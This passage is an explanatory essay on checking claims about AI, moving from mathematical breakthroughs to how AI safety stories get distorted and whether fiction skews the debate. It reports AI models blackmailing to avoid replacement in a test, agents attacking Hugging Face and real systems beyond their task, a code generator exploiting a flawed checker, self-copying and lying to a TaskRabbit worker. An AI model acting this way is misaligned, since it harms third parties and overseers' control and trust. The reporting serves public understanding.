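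A paper from November 2026 gives a much clearer account of who did what. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a new algorithm for finding the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. As Scott Aaronson relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

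Their statement is more convincing than a similar one from OpenAI would be, because researchers normally gain from claiming a paper's ideas as their own. It also shows that people may still have substantial work to do when AI is said to have discovered a result, including taking responsibility for deciding that the result is right.

### Whether the result is new, and who gets the credit

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. These are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. ErdosProblems.com listed the ten as open, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found already published solutions. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged the mistake, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős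 Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it is a literature search. Lean would not have caught the mistake, because a proof copied from a 1970s journal is as valid as a new one. Only a search of earlier work, ideally by a specialist, can establish that a result is new.

This mistake is much more likely to recur with the specialised questions in OpenAI's release than with a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Few people would know where to look for an old solution to a specialised question, whereas any earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been front-page news.

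A new result can also depend on other people's ideas. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). The theorem is correct and new, but the AI did not start from nothing. This matters to forecasters because an AI that completes a programme people have spent years preparing may do much less well in a field without that preparation.

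Mathematicians had made similar complaints in August, when Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted one who wanted OpenAI to meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it was doing so and would make small updates to the paper. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Settling that dispute would take records of what the model had access to, which only OpenAI has, because checking the proof is not enough. One mathematician who looked at some of the October papers found that they cited other people's work better.

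### Who gains from the announcement

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have both used mathematics as marketing. A famous problem is simple to publicise, and nobody can accuse a company of designing it to be easy. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

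On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It did not identify them, so outsiders could not check the claim for two weeks. Meanwhile, the advisory group urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result, and to avoid using results as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October, OpenAI gave an average figure for the computing and published the prompts for only ten results.

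The group's involvement was not an endorsement. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use.

A commercial motive for a claim is a reason to give more weight to people with opposing interests, but the claim can still be true, as the September announcement turned out to be. One of the most enthusiastic reactions to OpenAI's release came from a researcher at Anthropic, its main competitor, who called it "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history". Critics can have interests too, since some of them now compete with these models to solve the same problems.

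### A speedup that came from the test

Engineering claims need the same checks, but the developer usually wrote the test used to verify them. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs for graphics chips. The company reported that these programs ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard software. Users who tried them soon found that one program, supposedly about 150 times as fast, was actually about three times slower.

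Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had cheated. The company had verified the results with test code that had a flaw in how it handled memory. The system had found this flaw, which let some of the programs avoid the check that their answers were correct. A program that avoids this check can skip the calculation and finish very quickly.

A simple calculation can often show that a claimed speedup is impossible. Suppose an operation has to read 3 gigabytes of data, and the chip can read 3,000 gigabytes a second. No program can finish in less than a thousandth of a second. If the standard software takes two thousandths, the largest possible speedup is 2, and a reported speedup of 100 must come from a fault in the test or from a program that does less work.

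Even a genuine theoretical speedup may not make real programs faster. OpenAI's release included a method for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI, that needs fewer steps than any earlier method for large enough matrices. According to a summary reproduced by thezvi, nobody had yet found a case where it was faster in practice. The result is a major theorem about the limits of computation, but it won't reduce the cost of training next year's models.

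### Claims that AI cannot do something

Readers need to know the date of a dismissal as much as the date of an announcement. In August 2025, after models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a mathematics professor argued in Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* that there was little cause for worry. The professor wrote that olympiad problems take hours, whereas research problems can take years, and that chatbots' arguments tended to be right on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". The essay also quoted Buzzard, who had won an olympiad gold medal as a student but was still in no position to help the research mathematicians at Cambridge.

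Much of this was accurate. An exam is weak evidence about research, and the professor had tested the chatbots on research questions and reported the results. The mistake was to feel reassured about future models because the exam evidence was weak and the models then available had failed. Thirteen months later, an Anthropic model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem before Buzzard finished his own project to do so, as he recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026). In his introduction to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Buzzard wrote that in 2024 he would probably not have believed a description of mathematics in 2026.

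The seven questions would have improved the professor's argument by narrowing "AI can't do research mathematics" to "The chatbots I tried this summer made subtle mistakes on the research questions I gave them." The narrower claim is useful, and it stays true after the next model makes the broader one out of date.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

AI took about five years to go from scoring below schoolchildren in arithmetic to solving research problems. In 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on simple word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes part of the improvement to training on problems with checkable answers.

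Some engineering has the same advantage. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended, and when engineers can specify exactly what a program must do, they can check an AI's work in a similar way. Most requests for software are not that exact, and biology has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Testing a proposed drug in trials takes years, and an explanation of why a company's sales fell may never get a clear test.

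Even in mathematics, Lean speeds up only the checking of proofs. An expert still had to spend time deciding which of OpenAI's results mattered. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Buzzard went through thirty of the company's manuscripts in his own specialism and considered only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof.

The reliability of a check matters as well as the effort it takes. A perfect checker would pick out exactly the 372 successes from OpenAI's 4,000 problems. If the same system had the same success rate in a field where the check accepts every correct result but also 5% of incorrect ones, about 181 of the 3,628 failures would pass, and about a third of the accepted results would be wrong. If the system solved only 1% of the problems, about five in six accepted results would be wrong.

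## Telling real events from tests and stories in AI safety news

An announced breakthrough usually comes with something to check, such as a proof or a program, but an alarming story about AI often reaches readers as a headline or an anecdote retold by several people. Each of them can leave out a detail that seemed minor, such as that researchers had invented the situation.

Tracing a story means finding the earliest document that describes the event. This may be a transcript, an incident report or a system card, in which a developer describes a new model's tests and failures. The document should show whether the story describes a real event, a test or something imagined. Looking for corrections also helps, because people often revise their first account.

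### The drone that "killed its operator"

In June 2023, The Irish Times (2023) and other outlets reported that an AI-controlled US military drone had killed its operator in a test. The Irish Times included the Air Force's denial lower down in its article.

The story came from a talk in London that May by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. The organiser, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published a summary, which The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes at length. In Hamilton's account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed permission from a human operator, who sometimes refused. The drone killed the operator to stop the refusals. When training penalised that, the drone instead destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

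None of this had happened, even in a simulation. On 2 June the Society added a note in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. The War Zone pointed out that the Air Force's press office might not know about an obscure test at one base. That is a fair point, but Hamilton held a senior post at that base and had withdrawn the story himself. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no details of who had devised the thought experiment. The story kept spreading. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, traced one version to an Instagram video posted on the day of the correction.

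The remaining argument is that a system rewarded for one outcome may remove any obstacle to it, including the person in charge. Hamilton still thought this plausible, and readers can judge the argument on its merits, but it isn't a test result.

The reporters who believed the story had some reason to, because Hamilton's job was relevant and the summary quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation". But nobody had a record of the test that gave its date, place and software. Without such a record, even a direct quotation from an official is only a self-report.

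### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In May 2025 the magazine Entrepreneur published Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down*, about Claude Opus 4. Its source was the system card that Anthropic released with the model.

Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at an invented company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails in the test implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs the model threatened to reveal the affair, even though the emails described the replacement as more capable and said it shared the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

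The system card also describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. This is consistent with the 84% because that figure is the rate within a scenario Anthropic built to produce the behaviour. Most situations produced nothing like it, and Anthropic saw no sign of the tendency in ordinary use.

In June, Anthropic published a follow-up study in which models from many developers sometimes took similarly harmful actions. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4's highest blackmail rate in that study was 96%.

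Critics objected that the test forced the model's choice. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, called the scenarios "highly contrived" and argued that the coverage presented design flaws as deliberate deception. Anthropic had disclosed that it designed the test so that blackmail was the model's only way to improve its odds of survival. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The Entrepreneur headline is therefore wrong about what would usually happen if someone tried to shut the model down.

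But the set-up didn't force the model to blackmail anyone, because it could have accepted being replaced. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in every run of the follow-up test, so the result depends on the model as well as on the scenario.

Anthropic replied to the critics that this was a real failure of training. It now thinks the behaviour came mainly from pretraining. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the pretraining text included internet writing that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Anthropic's later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and failed to correct the behaviour in a model acting as an agent. This would explain the behaviour's origin, but the threats in the transcripts are still a measured result.

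### AI 2027

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) is a typical headline from the release of the AI 2027 scenario. The press had reason to call the scenario a prediction, since the article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, as predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* qualifies its dates in the first footnote. The forecasters disagreed about dates, and their median for human-level AI was somewhat later than the date in the story, which was roughly their mode, the single most likely date. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander answers "Sort of no" when he takes up whether they really expected things to move so fast. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but they kept the story's date because he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year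 and changing the story would have been a nuisance.

The difference between a mode and a median can be large. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives these probabilities for the year in which an event happens:

| Year | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

The forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but they give the event a 20% chance of happening that year and a 30% chance of happening by the end of it. Their median is in 2029. A journalist who writes "expert predicts 2027" has correctly reported the most likely year, but most readers will think the forecaster expects the event by then.

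Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that AI 2027 was one of many possible futures, and that the real one would probably differ from it in many ways. Alexander describes two outcomes. In one, AI systems turn against people as early as 2030. In the other, people keep control of AI, but power ends up with a small group of company owners and officials. Quoting either ending as "what the researchers predict" leaves out that it is only one possibility.

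AI 2027 is a scenario, and good evidence of what its writers thought was the most likely path in early 2025. The case for its dates rests on a separate timelines model with serious weaknesses. Real progress has since stayed fairly close to the pace the scenario describes, which makes the forecasters more credible but doesn't confirm the parts that haven't happened yet.

### A memo from June 2028

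On 23 February 2026, Invezz published *Citrini research* (2026), whose headline continued "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". The source was a long blog post by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, published the day before.

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is written as a financial memo dated June 2028. It looks back on a crisis in which AI agents replaced large numbers of office workers, who then stopped spending. Share prices have fallen by 38%, unemployment has jumped, and mortgages and private lending are in trouble. The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to model a risk that few people had explored. Invezz's headline put the imagined events in the future tense, which turned the scenario into a forecast, though the article itself was more cautious.

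The events in the memo were imaginary, but investors did sell shares on Monday 23 February. That afternoon, DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, named the memo as the main reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought the memo might have played a role in that day's 800-point fall in the Dow Jones, but warned that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Markets were already nervous about AI, so DePorre's confident explanation goes further than the evidence.

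Even if the memo caused the fall, investors need not have believed it. If they raised their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash by two percentage points, that alone would justify a fall of about 0.8%, though they would still consider the crash very unlikely. Some may have sold only because they expected others to sell.

The memo is useful because readers can question each step of its argument. For example, they can ask whether lost wages would reduce spending faster than cheaper services would increase it. Within the week, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal accusing believers in the crisis of ignoring basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Neither the memo nor the fall in share prices measures what AI will do to jobs.

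### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fifth headline was true, although it sounds the most like a film plot. On 21 July 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had admitted its AI models had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Several sources describe the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the link public five days later. At the end of August, OpenAI published a full report, and two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher published their own. These outside investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators stated that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

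OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents broke into Hugging Face's real servers and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed" and calls the incident a "warning shot".

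The Hugging Face incident began in a test, but saying "it happened in a test" is misleading because the agents obtained some of a real company's private data. In the blackmail test, by contrast, the engineer and the affair were invented.

In July OpenAI thought the agents had been trying to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues later corrected this, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass tasks they believed were impossible. The agents had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

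Some coverage also understated what happened. On 29 July Fortune claimed in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The passage under it relied partly on a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent had not been trying to break things. But an agent can know that something is off limits without wanting to cause damage. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway.

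How common the behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing soon joined it. The low figure is how often an agent in this evaluation attacked Hugging Face, and the high one is how often agents joined in once they had found others doing it. Neither rate applies to the products OpenAI sells, which have more safeguards and rarely face the same conditions. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

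METR has since proposed a list of what reports on such incidents should cover. According to The Decoder, it includes which models were involved, the conditions, the safeguards in place, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether their training had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's July disclosure covered the first three in outline. The rest came out only in the August reports, which is a good reason not to draw firm conclusions about an AI's motives from the first week's news.

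Anthropic described the reverse confusion in September 2026. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, its models acted on real systems after being told they were in a simulation, and they tended to discount the evidence that the systems were real.

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in its September assessment because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now considers the behaviour biased and reckless, although it found no evidence that the models tried to conceal what they did or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

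### What a constructed scenario can show

A constructed scenario can show that a behaviour is possible. A single genuine transcript of a model blackmailing someone refutes the claim that it never would, however odd the circumstances. Running the same scenario on several models also lets researchers compare them, as with Opus 4 and its successors.

It can't show how often the behaviour occurs in use, because

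rate in use = share of sessions in which the situation arises × share of those in which the model does it

The blackmail test measured only the second factor, and only for one version of the situation. If a similar situation arose in one session in a million, an 84% rate would mean fewer than one case of blackmail per million sessions. If it arose in one session in ten thousand, the same rate would mean 84 cases per million. The scenario was not chosen for being common, so the test does not help decide between these figures.

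The second factor may also differ outside the test. A model may treat an obviously artificial company as a story and act more dramatically than it would at a real one, or it may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

For the same reasons, a score of zero is weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on invented situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on examples in which people faced the ethical dilemmas and the model advised them improved behaviour more widely. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

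Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents involved misbehaviour more serious than its tests before release had revealed, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic then built a simulation of the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is reasonable evidence of improvement. But the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

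### Signs of a mistaken report

One common warning sign is a number of incidents, or a percentage, without the number of cases behind it. The cases counted should be only those in which the event could have happened. In July Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Dividing four by 481 million gives a misleadingly low rate of one in 120 million, because fewer than 2% of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and a model without access could not have caused such an incident.

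Another sign is a phrase such as "tried to escape" with no mention of who supplied the goal and the opportunity. In a July 2025 lecture, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it, and told the audience, "This has already happened". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traced the story to tests by Apollo Research, in which people had told the chatbot to pursue a goal "at all cost" and given it an email explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that his source was a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The opportunities for self-copying described there were also fictional, so whichever document he relied on, Hinton left out the artificial setting.

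Sometimes a headline needs only the words "in a test" to be accurate. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explains clearly that the company was fictional and the AI's options were limited, but not in the headline, which is all that many people will have seen.

A vivid quotation that no document supports, like Hamilton's, deserves the most suspicion, but even an official document can leave out important facts. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told how GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, hired a person through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. His version closely follows OpenAI's system card. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight, but Quanta Magazine went back to the transcripts and found that researchers had told it to hire someone, supplied the account, a false name and a credit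 card, and dealt with the website on its behalf. They had also reminded the model what it was doing when it lost track.

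## Does fiction distort the debate about AI safety?

The drone that never killed its operator is a small example of a much broader complaint, that public debate about AI safety confuses reality with fiction. People who say this may mean any of four things:

- Films and novels have given the public a false picture of how AI could be dangerous.
- Speculation about future catastrophes draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.
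- Talk of danger advertises AI companies' products, or helps those companies obtain rules that suit them.
- Researchers treat thought experiments as if they were evidence.

The argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to sell software and the argument that films mislead the public need different evidence, because either could be true without the other. A newer claim is that stories about hostile AI may affect how AI behaves, because companies train it on text that includes such stories.

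### Killer robots and the public's picture of AI

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is the fullest statement of the complaint about films. The Royal Society wrote it with a Cambridge research centre where Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal study stories about AI, after four workshops with more than 150 experts. It reports that popular English-language stories usually give AI a human body and show it leading to either paradise or disaster.

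Films often show AI as a hostile robot for reasons that have little to do with computer science. Actors need bodies to play, stories need conflict, and a perfect world is dull. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. In Britain, many news outlets illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator, whereas in Japan the usual picture of an intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

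The argument that fiction distorts the debate has three premises: that the stories are unrealistic, that people get their beliefs about AI from them, and that those beliefs lead to bad decisions. The Royal Society worried that false fears could distract from existing problems, such as biased automated decisions, and lead to rules against the wrong things. It was equally worried about false hopes, which can inflate an investment bubble.

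There is plenty of evidence for the first premise and much less for the second. *Scary Robots* (2019) examined how far the British public accepts utopian and dystopian stories about AI, but a survey of beliefs can't show where people got them. Anxious people may choose frightening films. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) mostly thought the dominant stories came from science fiction, but this is evidence about experts' opinions, not the public's. A better test would randomly assign people to watch a film about AI or a film about something else, then ask about their beliefs weeks later.

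News coverage is also less apocalyptic than the complaint implies. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites a large international study in which most headlines about AI were neutral, though negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively about 24% of the time. Many more people use AI now than in 2018, so they depend less on films for their idea of it.

Even if films mislead people, an idea's appearance in fiction doesn't make it false. Novelists wrote about people travelling to the Moon long before NASA sent anyone there. An analysis presented at the workshops found that losing control of AI was a recurring theme in a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, and many safety researchers worry about the same thing. Films can be right about this danger even if they misrepresent how it would arise.

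The incidents of 2026 support that distinction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored. They had no bodies, didn't hate anyone and hadn't suddenly become conscious. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four kinds of failure: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. People who expect dangerous AI to look like the Terminator would miss these failures.

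So the incidents are further evidence that films give a false picture, but they also make it harder to justify dismissing the danger because of films. Part of the 2018 report is now out of date too. It described many popular narratives as "decades if not centuries away" from technological reality, which is still fair for human-like robots with feelings, but AI systems that take harmful actions nobody asked for arrived within eight years.

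### Whether future risks crowd out present harms

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Bender had made a similar argument that March with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI, and others, in response to a call for a pause in AI development. *Nature* also urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

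*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) increases hype and investment in AI, and whether these effects distract people from existing harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, since it attracted money and also made people worry about where AI was heading. Extra investment also doesn't necessarily make anyone less concerned about bias. The paper does accept that executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves.

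The distraction argument also relies on the assumption that more concern about one problem means less about another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that this is usually false. Someone who learns that AI companies can't fully control their systems may also become more willing to believe that those systems discriminate.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York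 Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

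| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first test | Change in the June 2024 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall in perceived impact looks like distraction. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and it did not appear in the larger repeat. The result for June is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

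Sympathy for the existential-risk camp doesn't explain the finding. When Emma Hoes announced the paper, she described the future risks as "sci-fi doom".

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a handful of headlines, not what a newspaper covers over a year or how a government spends its money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in its review of the evidence, and contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. An institution's budget is limited, so if a research council has £10 million for AI safety and spends £8 million on catastrophic risks, only £2 million is left for everything else. The argument about institutions seems much more plausible than the one about individuals, and comparing grants, parliamentary hearings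 and regulators' staffing before and after 2023 would test it.

Talk of extinction also may not hold the public's attention long enough to crowd out other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce a sustained public movement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about more personal risks, such as job loss or harm to mental health.

The distinction between present and future harms has become less clear. In 2023, an AI agent attacking a company without instructions was a speculative risk, but this has since happened and harmed the target. People who study bias and people who study loss of control can both use that case to demand outside inspection of AI companies.

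### Danger as advertising

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the advertising argument its best-known name, "criti-hype". He meant criticism that repeats a company's boasts about its technology and turns them into warnings. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI, calling claims of ruin what "people tell you when they're selling something". According to this argument, saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and therefore worth buying.

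The usual reply to the charge that warnings about AI are a sales technique is that many of the people giving them have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, is a university professor. This is a good reply, although academics and charities can gain attention and funding from such warnings.

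This argument is a weaker answer to Vinsel, who was criticizing the critics. A sincere professor who believes an exaggerated claim about what AI can do will spread it just as effectively as a salesperson. The remedy is to check any claim about capability, whoever makes it, before discussing the dangers. If a system really can find security flaws that experts missed, a warning about it isn't hype, even if the warning also helps to sell the system.

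The argument that AI companies use doom as advertising also fits some of their behaviour poorly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei criticized people who talk about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", and complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. These criticisms would be odd if he were using doom to advertise, though an AI company may also gain from appearing sober.

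The break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to explain as marketing, and it means that warnings about AI agents no longer depend entirely on the word of the people who sell them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI, and it had no obvious reason to advertise a competitor's product by announcing that its own servers had been hacked.

### Danger as a route to favourable rules

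Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase in November 2026 about Amodei's proposal for laws on the most advanced AI developers, including mandatory outside testing.

The worry has a sound economic basis. Suppose complying with a law costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a new competitor with $40 million would spend half of its revenue. The large company might support the law for that reason alone, and frightening stories would help get it passed.

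But the same law could prevent a disaster. Car makers may gain when safety rules keep out cheap rivals, but seat belts still work. The details of a testing law are a better guide to whether it is a good idea than Amodei's sincerity is. They include which companies the law would cover, whether small ones would be exempt, who would choose the testers, and whether the testers could stop a release by one of the law's supporters. A proposal that exempts small developers and lets a regulator block releases by the largest ones is less open to Sacks's objection, though it could still protect today's leaders from anyone trying to catch up.

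### Thought experiments as evidence

A 2023 *Washington Post* article, which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes, described existential risk from AI as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Narayanan and Kapoor made the objection more carefully in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no past cases or established theory to base them on. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that it is premature to work urgently on controlling superhuman AI when nobody has a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

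In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the AI 2027 scenario and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both depend on an older sequence of ideas, in which AI improves itself rapidly, becomes far more capable than people, and then pursues goals that are lethal to them. Checking each step separately is the right approach, because a vivid story can hide the fact that all of them must hold. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of the whole sequence would be 12.5%.

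El Louadi is less fair when he writes that both works present humanity's destruction or obsolescence as almost certain within a decade. That description fits AI 2027 poorly, since people keep control of AI in one of its two endings.

Risks without precedent can't be studied by counting past cases. In 1950 nobody could have estimated the chance of a nuclear war between superpowers from a list of earlier ones, but planners still had to think about how one might start. *Big bang, low bar* adds that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths.

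That argument justifies investigating a risk, but it doesn't establish the 1% figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the multiplication and still object that somebody made up the number. If any imagined catastrophe deserved attention just for being terrible enough, we would have no way to choose between them. A scenario is most useful when it identifies something people can check, such as whether AI agents conceal their mistakes.

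Stories seem to help people think of risks they would otherwise miss. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants listed possible harms from medical AI, and the researchers sorted the answers into 17 types. Without a story, 79% of the answers fell into three types: damage to health, loss of services and loss of privacy. Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across types, rose from 2.3 without a story to 2.9 with one, and to 3.7 when participants also discussed the story. Those values are what you would get if the answers were divided equally among about 5, 8 and 13 types.

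Some harms, such as political ones, came up only after discussion. But the experiment didn't test which harms were likely, so the longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

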